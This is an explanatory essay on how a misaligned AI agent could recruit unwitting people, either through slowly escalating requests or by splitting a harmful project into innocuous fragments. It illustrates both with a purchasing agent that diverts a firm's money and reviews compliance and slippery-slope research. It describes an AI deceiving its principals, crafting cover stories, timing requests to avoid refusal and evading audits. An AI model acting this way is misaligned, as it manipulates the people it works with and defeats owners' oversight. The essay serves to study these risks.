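# Temporal escalation and task compartmentalization: two ways an AI could get harmful help from people who do not know it

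## Two strategies and what it means to help without knowing

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not approve. If such a system needed human help with something harmful, most people who understood the project would refuse, and some would report it. Temporal escalation and compartmentalization are two ways the AI could try to get help anyway. In temporal escalation (escalation, for short), the AI asks one person for a series of favours, each a little more serious than the last. In compartmentalization, it divides the project among many people so that none of them can see the project's purpose from their own part. Spies, swindlers and military planners have long used both strategies on human helpers, and most of the evidence on how well they work comes from those cases.

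The organiser is the person, state or AI that directs such a project and knows its purpose. A helper is a person who does part of the work. A fragment is the part of a compartmentalized project that one helper sees, and a cover story is a false but plausible account of what a task is for. The AI is usually an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself with tools such as email, payments and websites.

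The harmful aim can arise without any human wanting it. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal paper on agents that recruit people, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through a freelance site to establish the company and organise its meetings. The user returns some weeks later and is appalled. Krook also considers users who do want the crime, and outsiders who slip their own instructions into what the agent reads. A hired helper would have trouble telling these cases apart, since in each one the helper receives a message offering paid work.

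### Why an AI would need people

An agent can write letters, place orders and move money it already controls without help, but it cannot do physical tasks such as carrying a box. This is the most obvious reason for it to hire a person, and Krook builds much of the paper on it. A hired person can drive, lift things and meet people face to face for the agent, and can also use their senses, for example to smell whether food has gone off. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes an online marketplace where software can already buy such errands.

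AI agents also need people for reasons that have little to do with having a body. A contract or payment approval requires a signature from someone who can be held responsible for it later. An article in the magazine *Noema*, quoted on the blog Daily Planet, lists "bearers of liability" alongside sensors and verifiers as roles that agents need people to fill.

Banks require proof of identity before they open an account. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models could copy themselves and keep running. The tests included a simple identity check, and UK AISI called the ability to pass one crucial for a rogue agent trying to reach traditional financial services. The models it tested, the best of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled with such checks. Those models are long out of date, so their failure is poor evidence about current ones. But UK AISI also expected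 that human assistance could make up for what the models lacked. That point is less dated, because a person with a passport can pass the check in person.

People also have access, such as a key card, a login or a desk inside the building, and they have other people's trust. A supplier will probably carry out an odd request from a bookkeeper with ten years in the job, but might phone to check if the same request came from a purchasing system.

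In the joint interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the research group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long AI will need people. Cotra thinks AI that can sustain its own existence is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. But their question is whether AI systems could keep their own population growing if every human died. That is a much higher bar than doing without a human helper on one project, and an AI could come close to meeting it and still need a person's signature for a particular task.

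Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, is an early statement of the idea in the AI-safety literature. Yudkowsky argued that a very fast mind would not stay limited to the speed of human hands for long, and that to get past that limit it might need only one person online whom it could pay, blackmail or fool with the right background story. Escalation and compartmentalization mostly concern the people an AI could fool. Often the AI would also pay them, because a fair wage for an ordinary-looking job is a good cover story.

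### One firm, two versions

Suppose a firm has handed its purchasing to an AI agent. The agent finds suppliers, places orders and prepares payments for a human bookkeeper to approve. The agent is misaligned and sets out to divert money to a purpose the owners have not approved.

In version A it works on the bookkeeper alone. Over some months it sends her eight requests, each with a reason attached:

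1. Correct a wrong date on an invoice.
2. Enter an invoice in last month's books, because it arrived late.
3. Pay a small supplier a week early, because the supplier is short of cash.
4. Pay the same supplier before the delivery note has come in.
5. Approve a payment alone while the manager who normally countersigns is on holiday.
6. Carry on without the countersignature after the manager returns, to save time.
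7. Approve a payment whose invoice will follow.
8. Approve several payments that have no invoices.

The first request is good bookkeeping. Few bookkeepers would agree to the eighth if it came first.

In version B the bookkeeper gets no unusual request. The agent posts forty ordinary jobs, each taken by a different contractor. One designs a letterhead, another translates a price list, another collects the post from an address, and another types figures from paper forms into a spreadsheet. Together they produce a supplier that exists only on paper, and when the payment to it reaches the bookkeeper, it looks much like the one for printer toner. The only payment each contractor sees is their own fee. Krook likens the organiser of such a scheme to the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only character to know the whole plan. In Krook's example, an agent breaks a terrorist attack into five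 legal errands, so that a person who runs only one does not know about the others.

### Failing to add up the facts, and never having them

Suppose an auditor has time to read everything a helper has seen. The auditor would find the problem in the bookkeeper's eight emails, probably quickly, but would not find it in the translator's material, because the translator saw only a price list.

Nearly all the other differences between the two strategies follow from what the helper has seen. Under escalation, the helper has seen every request but doesn't recognize what they amount to together, or explains them away. Under compartmentalization, the helper lacks the facts needed to recognize the harm, however clever or conscientious they are.

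The distinction between the two strategies is not perfectly clear in practice. After request 3, the auditor would find nothing in the bookkeeper's emails either, because there is nothing yet to find. The bookkeeper starts out with few facts, like everybody else, and learns more with time. She never learns where the money ends up, but from around request 5 or 6 she knows enough to see that she is approving payments nobody has checked. An organiser can also combine the strategies, for instance by picking one of the forty contractors and leading that person on to larger jobs.

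The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the case of John, who presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. On the common view, John is not directly to blame unless he was aware of what he was doing "under an appropriate description", which means he would have to know that he was starting a treadmill with Mary on it, not just that he was pressing a button.

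A contractor in version B is in John's position, knowing the work only as "translating a price list," which is a true description of it. The bookkeeper is harder to classify. She has a true and fairly harmless description for nearly every request, such as correcting a date or paying a supplier early. But her work can also be described as helping to move money out of the firm unchecked, which she could work out but hasn't.

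Whether that excuses her depends on what sort of awareness blame requires. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that the relevant belief must be consciously in mind at the moment of acting, which would give the bookkeeper an excuse, at least in principle. Others reply that this excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, and if only conscious beliefs counted, people could avoid blame by taking care not to think. The reply is a good one, but it doesn't settle the bookkeeper's case, because she may never have known the fact that mattered, as the babysitter once did, but only the pieces of it. Even if stored beliefs count, we still have to decide whether they include a conclusion she never drew.

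Much therefore depends on why she never drew it. Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person unaware of the wrong in what they later do. John's might be throwing away the booklet that explained the button. Most philosophers think that such self-inflicted ignorance does not excuse the person, or at least not completely. The bookkeeper's equivalent of the booklet is the supplier's file, which she could have opened at request 4.

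Whether she was to blame for leaving it shut depends on whether she realised at the time that opening it mattered, which is the original question moved one step back. Zimmerman and others use this regress to argue that people are blameworthy for much less than most people suppose. Escalation fits their argument uncomfortably well, because at every step the bookkeeper can say that the request looked ordinary beside the last one, and she will usually be right.

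### Four states of knowledge

At any moment, a helper is in one of four states. An unwitting helper neither knows nor suspects that the work serves a harmful project. A suspecting helper has noticed something that does not fit but has not decided what it means. A wilfully blind helper suspects wrongdoing and deliberately avoids confirming it. A knowing helper understands that the project is harmful and does the work anyway. Criminal law has doctrines for some of these states, including one for the "innocent agent", a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime and who lacks the guilty knowledge the crime requires.

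American law enforcement uses a coarser scale for money mules, people who move money, often the proceeds of crime, for someone else. *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), divides them into three groups. Unwitting mules generally believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner. Witting mules ignore warning signs or are wilfully blind, and may keep opening accounts after bank staff warn them. Complicit mules know their role, and some recruit others.

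According to the IC3 notice, members of the middle group "generally begin as an unwitting mule". People therefore move along the scale while doing much the same work as before. IC3 gives no figures, so "generally" is the investigators' impression and not a measured rate, but it fits what the U.S. Department of Justice reports about motive. The department attributes the conduct of witting mules to financial gain or to "an unwillingness to acknowledge their role". The second motive can apply to the bookkeeper even if she gains no money, because by request 7 she can't admit what she is being asked for without also admitting what she did at requests 5 and 6.

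The agencies' middle group includes two kinds of people worth distinguishing. Someone who suspects that something is wrong may still call the bank the next day, while someone who is wilfully blind has already decided not to. Krook describes roughly this second attitude in hired helpers who suspect a crime and take a "don't ask questions" approach. Both kinds keep working, so they can look identical from outside for weeks, but the suspecting helper is much more likely to help anyone trying to stop the project.

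The bookkeeper may well pass through three of the four states in three months, perhaps all four, without any single email marking the change. Most of the forty contractors will probably stay unwitting to the end. One or two may wonder why a supplier needs a stranger to collect its post, but they can do very little to confirm the suspicion, because if they ask, they get a cover story. A contractor who avoids the question ends up knowing hardly less than one who asks it, so wilful blindness under compartmentalization is hard to tell from an ordinary lack of curiosity.

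How much a helper's state should matter to blame is something Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin tried to set out in a 2013 book, *On Complicity and Compromise*. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, gives it as a formula:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the helper's blameworthiness for complicity. BF is how bad the main wrong is, CF is how much the helper contributed to it, and SP is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew of contributing and knew that the thing was wrong. Because RF multiplies both terms, a helper whose RF is zero bears no blame, however bad the result or essential the contribution. The multiplication should not be taken too literally, since badness has no obvious unit of measurement, but it clarifies the contractors' position. Their RF is zero,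 so the formula assigns them no blame even if the project needs every one of their forty fragments.

Whether the bookkeeper is complicit depends on a looser phrase in the same framework, which requires only that a helper should have known. By that standard, she can be complicit while she is still explaining the requests away, but the standard doesn't settle at which of the eight requests she became complicit.

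## How a series of growing requests draws in one helper

Successful escalation follows a fairly fixed order. The organiser makes a small request, and the helper agrees. Agreeing slightly changes how she sees herself or her relationship with the organiser. She then judges the next request, which is slightly larger, against the favour she has already done. After several rounds, refusing is harder because it implies that she should have refused before.

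The eight requests to the bookkeeper follow this order. Correcting a wrong date is such a small favour that refusing would be odd. Iranian handlers who recruit Israelis online have similarly started people on jobs as minor as spraying graffiti. By request 3, the early payment, she may see herself as someone who looks out for small suppliers, and the agent as a colleague with sensible reasons. In request 4, the agent asks her to pay before the delivery note arrives. This probably breaches the firm's rules, but compared with request 3 it adds only a few more days' risk with the same supplier.

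Refusing gets harder as the requests go on. At request 2 she can refuse and lose nothing. By request 6, when the agent asks her to carry on without the countersignature, she has already approved a payment alone. She can still say that the manager's holiday justified the first payment and that nothing justifies this one. But she has to make that distinction herself, and doing so may lead her to question whether the holiday was a good enough reason.

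Psychologists have mostly studied these steps one at a time, often with students and in sessions of about an hour. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

### Small favours first

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser's 1966 paper *Compliance Without Pressure* describes an experiment in which they telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they called back and asked whether five or six men could come to the house for two hours and list every product in the cupboards. Among the women who had answered the soap questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who got only the large request. Psychologists use the term "foot-in-the-door effect" for the tendency to agree more readily to a large request after agreeing to a small one.

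Two further groups helped to show why the small request made women more likely to agree to the search. Some women agreed to answer the soap questions but were never asked them, and 33% of these later agreed to the search. Others only heard a description of the caller's organisation, and 28% agreed. So doing the favour seems to matter more than knowing who is asking. But with 36 women in each group, the gap between this 33% and the 53% among women who answered the questions could be chance.

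In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked residents to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed. Among people who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a three-inch sign about safe driving, 76% did. Even an unrelated first favour, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful, raised agreement to about 47%, although a different person made the second request. Freedman and Fraser proposed that someone who has done a favour starts to see herself as the kind of person who does favours.

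Nobody has since obtained an effect as large, according to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled fifteen years of experiments and found a small average effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), found a correlation of only 0.17 between a prior small request and agreement, even under the best conditions. That corresponds roughly to 58 people in 100 agreeing after a small request and 41 in 100 without one. The correlation is about 0.3 for the cupboard experiment and about 0.6 for the best lawn-sign result.

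*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* also reports a direct replication, in Poland and Ukraine, of the original experiment. In 2003, making a small request first made people more likely to agree to the larger one in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it made no significant difference in either country, and people had become less willing to comply in general. Perhaps people have grown warier of strangers who phone them with requests. If so, that wariness offers little protection to the bookkeeper, who works with the agent every day.

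According to *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, the effect also needs a prosocial topic, meaning a request that seems to help somebody. It depends on whether the first request came with an incentive, but not on the time between the two requests. The role of incentives fits Freedman and Fraser's explanation, since a person who is paid for a favour can think she agreed for the money. But if people infer what they are like from what they have done, as that explanation holds, a more demanding first favour should have a stronger effect, and the meta-analysis did not find this.

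Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, offered an explanation for the technique's mixed results. A first request can set off at least six processes, including self-perception, a wish to be consistent, conformity to what others do, and reactance, which is resistance to feeling pushed. Some of these make people more likely to agree and some make them less likely, so the result depends on which ones a particular request sets off. Reactance is probably why the technique can backfire. Tanya Chartrand, Susan Pinckert and Jerry Burger found that when the same person made the second request immediately after the first, people agreed less often than those who had received no first request.

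The purchasing agent is the same requester every time, but it can wait weeks between requests. The requests are prosocial because they help a supplier that is short of cash, and the bookkeeper gets no bonus for each favour. These conditions favour the effect, but it is still small. Most of the experiments also stop after two requests, so they don't show whether the gain from one small favour builds up over eight, as escalation would require if it relied on this effect alone.

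### Commitment to what one has already done

The later steps depend more on escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing or doubtful course because of what they have already put in. Unlike temporal escalation, which the organiser carries out, escalation of commitment happens in the helper and can occur without any organiser.

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is the classic experiment. Staw had 240 business students play a company's financial officer. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million of research money, and for the other half, a previous officer had already chosen. The students then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly over the following years, and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had failed gave the same division about $13 million of the new money on average, while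 the other three groups gave it between $8 million and $10 million.

Staw concluded that people gave more money to the struggling division to justify their own earlier decision. The division may have needed the money most, but students who had inherited the failure from someone else saw the same figures and did not give it more.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis of this research by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, found that people do commit more when they are personally responsible for the first decision and when they have already sunk money into it. Other features of the project and the organisation around it also had an influence. The sunk-cost effect has replicated better than the responsibility effect. In the 2014 Many Labs project, Richard Klein and colleagues asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples to imagine holding a ticket to a football match on a freezing day.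 People who imagined having paid for the ticket were keener to go than people who imagined getting it free, by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is close to the original result. Scott Armstrong and colleagues used the responsibility design with marketing decisions in 1993 and found little sign of escalation.

What the bookkeeper has sunk into the arrangement is her good name, which neither experiment measured. I.e. the step from a football ticket to a set of irregular payments is a long one. Still, Staw's pattern suggests something about timing. His students put in more only after bad news. While the bookkeeper suspects nothing she has nothing to justify, and this process does little for the agent. It starts to matter when she begins to have doubts, which is also when she would otherwise be most likely to stop. (A new bookkeeper would have no past approvals to defend, and changing the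 decision-maker is one of the remedies that experimenters have tried.)

The students could also hope the division would recover. The bookkeeper has a similar hope at request 7, because the agent tells her the invoice will follow. If it arrives, everything she has approved will look a little better.

### Milgram's thirty switches

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the most famous case of small steps leading people to do something they would not have chosen to do. In the version published in 1963, 40 men each sat at a machine with 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. An experimenter told them to give a man in the next room a shock for every wrong answer and to move up one switch each time. The man was an accomplice, and the shocks were fake. Twenty-six of the 40 continued to 450 volts.

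Steven Gilbert argued in 1981 that the gradual increase in shocks explained more of the participants' obedience than was usually recognized. Each shock is only 15 volts stronger than the last, so there is no obvious point at which the instructions become unreasonable. A participant who refuses at 225 volts has to explain to himself why 210 was all right. The bookkeeper would have the same difficulty refusing request 6 after agreeing to request 5.

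It is a good argument, but Milgram's experiments do not test it, because no group was ordered to give 450 volts at the first mistake. Far fewer people would presumably have obeyed that order, but we don't know how many. One variation does show that small steps are not enough by themselves. Milgram let 40 participants choose the level of each shock instead of telling them to increase it. They used the same machine with the same 30 switches, and 38 of them never went above 150 volts.

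In Dominic Packer's 2008 reanalysis of eight of Milgram's conditions, refusals clustered at 150 volts, where the learner first asked to be let out. Later and louder cries of pain did not produce a similar cluster. This pattern counts against the idea of a smooth slope. If the series had no natural stopping point, refusals should have been scattered along it or become more common as the cries got worse. In the 1963 version, the learner never spoke but pounded on the wall at 300 volts, and refusals clustered around that point. No participant stopped before it, five stopped at it, and four more stopped one switch later.

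The voltage rose by the same amount at each step, so the size of the steps can't explain the clusters. Participants stopped when they got a new kind of information, especially that the other man no longer agreed to take part. Most of those who got past that point kept going. In one of the versions with a protest at 150 volts, 33 of 40 participants continued beyond it, and 26 of those 33 went to the end.

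In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger used this pattern to make a partial replication ethically acceptable by stopping every session just after the 150-volt point. Of 40 participants in the basic condition, 28 (70%) were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 30 participants first watched a supposed fellow participant refuse, and 63% of them were still ready to continue, more than one might have expected.

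The bookkeeper has no experimenter standing behind her, and she can go home and think about it. But she also hears no protest, because the owners don't know there is anything to protest. Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers ran an experiment closer to office work in the Netherlands in the 1980s. They told participants to make 15 increasingly discouraging remarks to a job applicant while he took a test, which could lose him the job. More than nine in ten made all 15, even though the applicant objected. People seem to find this administrative kind of harm easier to do than giving shocks. In Milgram's variations, obedience was also very high when somebody else pressed the switch.

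### Whether gradual wrongdoing goes unnoticed

Researchers use the phrase "slippery slope" for several claims, and evidence for one is often cited as if it supported the others. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* defines the moral slippery slope as a tendency to repeat and escalate unethical behaviour after starting it. Another claim is that people go further when temptation grows slowly than when it arrives all at once. A third is that observers may overlook someone else's misconduct if it worsens slowly enough.

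In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman had participants approve or reject another person's estimates of the money in jars of coins. In some groups the estimates rose above the true amount gradually, and in others they jumped. Across four experiments, participants were more likely to approve the inflated estimates when the change was gradual. Gino and Bazerman concluded that this was partly because participants failed to notice the change.

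Of these experiments, this one is closest to the bookkeeper's situation, because her job is to check payments that somebody else has prepared. In one respect she is more likely than the watchdogs to notice a problem, because a missing signature is easier to see than a few coins too many.

Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) tested whether people's own lies grow with repetition. They had 55 participants advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies, over 60 rounds for each set of incentives. Participants' overstatements grew from round to round when they benefited the participant, whether or not they also benefited the partner, but not when they helped the partner at the participant's expense. To separate the two motives more cleanly, a follow-up with 25 people used lies that benefited one side without affecting the other, and only the self-serving lies grew.

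Some participants did the task in a brain scanner. As the rounds went by, the same amount of dishonesty came with less activity in a region associated with emotion, mainly the amygdala, and a sharper fall predicted a bigger increase in lying on the next round. Participants may have been feeling less guilt, but the amygdala also responds to many other things.

The condition about self-interest makes the result hard to apply to the bookkeeper, because she gains nothing from the payments. If lying for somebody else's benefit does not grow with repetition, the best-known mechanism for the slippery slope may not apply to her unless the agent starts to reward her.

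David Welsh and colleagues (2015) controlled how fast the temptation to cheat grew, much as an organiser might control how fast requests grow. According to *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025), the payoff or the opportunities for cheating rose gradually for some participants and abruptly for others. In the last round everyone had the same incentive to cheat, but the gradual groups cheated more. Just before that round, participants were asked how far they agreed with various excuses for cheating. The gradual groups accepted more of them, and this appeared to account for the extra cheating.

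Reeck and Ariely asked what happens at the end of a slippery slope. In their pilot experiment, 36 students judged whether there were more dots to the left or the right of a diagonal line. In the paid round, answering "right" earned 5 cents and answering "left" earned half a cent, whether or not the answer was correct. On trials with more dots on the left, the students wrongly answered "right" 9% of the time before pay was introduced and 51% of the time afterward. Nineteen of them eventually switched to giving the higher-paying answer on every remaining trial. One switched only on the 89th trial but another switched on the third, so for some of them the change was hardly gradual.

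After the switch, the students also answered faster, taking about 0.4 seconds per trial instead of about 0.7. Reeck and Ariely infer that the students had stopped deliberating. Practice would also make people faster, so I put less weight on the change in speed than the researchers do, but I can easily imagine a bookkeeper approving a familiar supplier without opening the file.

Dishonesty does not always grow with repetition. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports an exploratory analysis in which dishonesty tended to decline over time. The paper suggests that the difference from Garrett's results comes from how participants were paid. Garrett's participants were paid for one randomly chosen round, whereas in this study every correct trial counted towards pay, so people may have got used to the money as well as to the lying. In experiments where people privately roll a die or toss a coin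 and report the result for pay, repetition produces no clear trend in either direction.

Dishonesty research also has a poor record. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) collected 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated that about 38% of exact repetitions would succeed, with a plausible range from 26% to 49%. In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one result, the results agreed with each other too well to be credible. In 2021 a journal retracted a paper on honesty by Gino, Bazerman, Ariely and two others over fabricated data. Harvard later revoked Gino's tenure after finding misconduct in several papers, a finding that Gino disputes. The retraction did not concern the slippery-slope experiments, and Bartoš stresses that the estimates cannot be used to judge any single article. But there is less independent confirmation than the number of papers suggests,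 because Ariely co-wrote both Garrett's paper and Reeck's, and Reeck and Ariely tested gradual change by reanalysing data that others had already published.

### A steep cliff

In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) tested whether gradual steps make people more likely to offer a large bribe, and found the opposite. Participants played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for contracts worth $120,000 each. In the abrupt condition, a player could bribe the official in charge by inviting him on a private holiday, which secured an advantage in all later rounds. In the gradual condition, the player could first invite him to a banquet, for a smaller advantage, and offer the holiday afterwards. The two routes cost the same in total, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe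 Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*.

More people offered the holiday when the option came abruptly. In the first experiment, with 86 students, the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher in the abrupt condition, as the journalist Tom Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*. For example, if a quarter of the players in the gradual condition had offered the holiday, about 62% would have done so in the abrupt one. The pattern held in three more experiments, including one with real money and one in which all the players were real people.

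Köbis and colleagues suggest that people can excuse one large act more easily than two, because each further act threatens their view of themselves as decent. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, which two of the researchers co-wrote, does not settle on an explanation. People may instead feel that a golden opportunity is finally giving them what they deserve.

I think a difference in who reached the final temptation explains much of the conflict with Welsh and colleagues. *Who Doesn’t?*, a study with an earlier version of the bribery game, gave the choice of a large bribe only to players who had taken the small one, which excluded a considerable share of them. If the 2017 game worked the same way, as descriptions of it suggest, players on the gradual route had two chances to behave well, compared with one on the abrupt route. But in Welsh's experiments, everybody reached the final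 round, whatever they had done before.

The point can be put as simple arithmetic. Let p₁ be the chance that a helper agrees to the first request, p₂ the chance that she agrees to the second given that she agreed to the first, and so on. Let q be the chance that she would agree to the last request if it came first. For eight requests, escalation gets further than asking outright only if

p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈ > q

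The product is about 0.66 if each p is 0.95, 0.43 if each is 0.9, and 0.17 if each is 0.8. In the bribery game q was high, because the holiday was a profitable move in a game with no real victim, and an extra step mostly gave people another chance to decline. For the bookkeeper q is close to zero. Few people in her job would approve several payments without invoices because a piece of software asked them to. Escalation could therefore succeed more often than the direct request even if four in five helpers dropped out before the last step.

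The experiments differ from the bookkeeper's case in two other ways. The players in all four experiments said they knew bribery was wrong, so small steps could not disguise it, whereas the early requests to the bookkeeper are ambiguous. The players also made their decisions in quick succession, which Köbis thinks may itself discourage people from repeating a corrupt act. An agent that waits three weeks between emails would avoid this problem, although none of the experiments here tested intervals like that.

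So the steep-cliff result doesn't show that escalation fails. It shows that an organiser with something tempting to offer may not need it.

### Where the bookkeeper is likely to refuse

Packer's clusters are a reason to look for the request that introduces a new kind of fact, not just the largest step. Requests 1 to 3 introduce none. Request 4 is the first with a missing document, but the reason is familiar and the note may well turn up. Request 5 removes a second person's check, which is a serious change, though the manager's holiday explains it and will soon be over.

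I think the bookkeeper is most likely to refuse at request 6. The excuse for request 5 no longer applies, and the manager is back at a desk down the corridor, so she can ask whether the payment is all right instead of deciding by herself. If the manager mentions the missing signatures before she asks, that is the closest parallel in this story to the learner asking to be let out. Request 8 is the other likely point of refusal, because several payments without invoices are hard to see as a small change from one late invoice.

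If she gets past request 6, she will probably go further. Of 33 people, 26 continued from 150 volts to the end, but that rate can't be used to estimate her chances because their whole ordeal was over within an hour. She has weeks to change her mind, but the number of approvals she would have to explain also grows during that time.

A helper who refuses one request may still grant a later one. People are slightly more willing to grant a modest request just after turning down a large one, and asking in this order is known as the door-in-the-face technique. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports a correlation of 0.15 for this effect and found that the technique works only if the second request follows quickly. *No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task* studied people with repeated chances to take a bribe and found no sign of moral licensing, in which refusing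 once makes someone feel entitled to give in the next time.

Whether she remains unaware is a separate question from whether she keeps helping. After request 3, when there starts to be something to notice, some of the evidence suggests that she may remain unaware for longer than one might think. In *Exploring the path to corruption*, people who had misapplied administrative procedures most often said that they had not considered their behaviour corrupt, whereas people who had paid or taken bribes most often explained that it was common practice. Her irregularities are all procedural. Some of those people were surely making excuses, but a missing delivery note doesn't feel like a crime, and the watchdogs in Gino and Bazerman's experiments failed to see a gradual change even though they had no payments of their own to excuse.

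From request 5 or 6, rationalising becomes the better explanation. By then she has something to justify, as Staw's students did when they stuck to their earlier decisions, and the agent has given her a reason for every step. Her reasons will mostly be true, such as that the supplier was short of cash or the manager was away. She may be suspicious for a few days before she starts rationalising. By request 8 it is hard to believe that she has noticed nothing, because several payments with no invoices are an abrupt change, and people tend to notice abrupt changes.

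## How splitting a project keeps each helper ignorant

By request 8 the bookkeeper has all the facts she needs to see what she is doing, while the forty contractors in version B never have nearly enough. A translator asked to translate a price list has no reason to refuse, so the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone gradually. But this approach involves a lot of work that escalation doesn't. The agent has to plan forty jobs, make them fit together and notice when one goes wrong, and the contractors can't help with the planning because they don't know there is a plan.

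### From one goal to forty jobs

The organiser first divides the goal into tasks, preferring ones that honest people also need done. If a task looks odd, it adds a cover story. It keeps the helpers from telling each other about their work, then combines their results.

Some work can be split into very small steps. At Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, a "computer" was at first a person with a desk calculator. Mary Frankel, who supervised the computers, wrote out each calculation on a form. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) explains how a form for averaging two numbers worked. One row showed where to find the first number, another showed where to find the second, a third had the instruction to add them, and a fourth had the instruction to halve the sum. Someone could fill in such forms correctly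 all day without knowing that the numbers concerned a bomb.

The pieces may be different, as with the paper supplier, or all the same, as when a thousand people each check part of one pile of photographs. Identical pieces are simpler for the organiser, who needs only one instruction and one cover story and can easily replace anyone who drops out.

Splitting a project keeps a helper ignorant mainly when the helper's piece has an ordinary use, as letterheads and translations do. In *Work the new digital sweatshops*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2009) describes a harder case, in which a person hired online synthesises a new chemical that somebody else then uses as a poison or in a bomb. The chemist stays unwitting only if the substance could plausibly have another use.

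Most helpers can be told the truth about their fragment, since the price list really does need translating. A helper asked to collect a stranger's post needs a little more explanation. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women operated the machines that separated uranium for the bomb. The engineer Theodore Rockwell (2007) recalled in *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"* that their managers described the product as "some sort of catalyst" and said the war effort had great need of it. The product was not a catalyst, but the need was real, and mentioning it probably helped because it explained the guards and the hurry, which a story about an ordinary product such as paint would not have done.

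The Manhattan Project needed fences, coloured badges and censors to keep helpers apart. An organiser who hires online gets most of that separation without such measures, because contractors on a freelance site work at home and rarely learn who else has taken a job from the same client. Many such services also ask workers not to disclose that they have worked for a particular firm, according to Zittrain's article.

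### What a single fragment gives away

Suppose one of the forty contractors wonders whether her client's project is harmful. How worried she should be depends on how common harmful projects are among clients who post jobs like hers, and on how much more often a harmful project would need this particular job than a harmless one would.

Say the odds are 1 to 10,000 that a client's project is harmful, before she looks at the job. And say that a harmful project is five times as likely as a harmless one to produce the fragment she sees. For example, 5 in 100 harmful projects might need a stranger to collect post, against 1 in 100 harmless ones. Nobody has measured either figure, so they only illustrate how the evidence adds up. The rule for updating odds is to multiply:

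new odds = old odds × 5

Her odds that the client is dishonest rise to 5 to 10,000, or about 1 in 2,000. That should hardly change what she does, because if every contractor in her position called the police, roughly 1,999 calls in 2,000 would be about honest clients.

Suppose somebody sees ten such fragments and knows they come from the same client. If the fragments are independent, each multiplies the odds by five. Five to the tenth power is 9,765,625, and dividing by 10,000 gives odds of about 977 to 1 that the project is harmful. The table shows how the odds grow, and how they would grow if harmful projects were a hundred times rarer.

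| Independent fragments seen together | Starting odds of 1 to 10,000 | Starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2,000 | 1 to 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 80 | 1 to 8,000 |
| 5 | about 1 to 3 | 1 to 320 |
| 6 | about 1.6 to 1 | 1 to 64 |
| 10 | about 977 to 1 | about 10 to 1 |

Harm becomes the more likely explanation at the sixth fragment with the first starting odds, and at the ninth with the second. If only one client in a hundred million is harmful, the odds of harm are still only about 1 to 10 after ten fragments, and an investigator who acted on them would usually accuse an honest client.

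Independence is the assumption more likely to fail. It means that, once we know whether a project is harmful, seeing one fragment doesn't help us predict the others. This is completely false when the fragments are identical. If ten people type figures from the same stack of forms, the first person's job is evidence, but the other nine add none because we could predict them from the first, whatever the forms are for. Even if all ten typists compared everything, the odds that the project is harmful would still be about 1 to 2,000. If ten fragments overlap so much that they provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the odds are 1 to 80.

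Evidence from different kinds of jobs can also overlap. A genuine new importer would need a letterhead, a translated price list and a postal address all at once, so finding the three together is less incriminating than multiplying would make it seem. But the combination can also count against the organiser. If forty ordinary jobs create a supplier with stationery and prices, and none involves any goods, the set is strange in a way that no single job is, and multiplying would understate the evidence.

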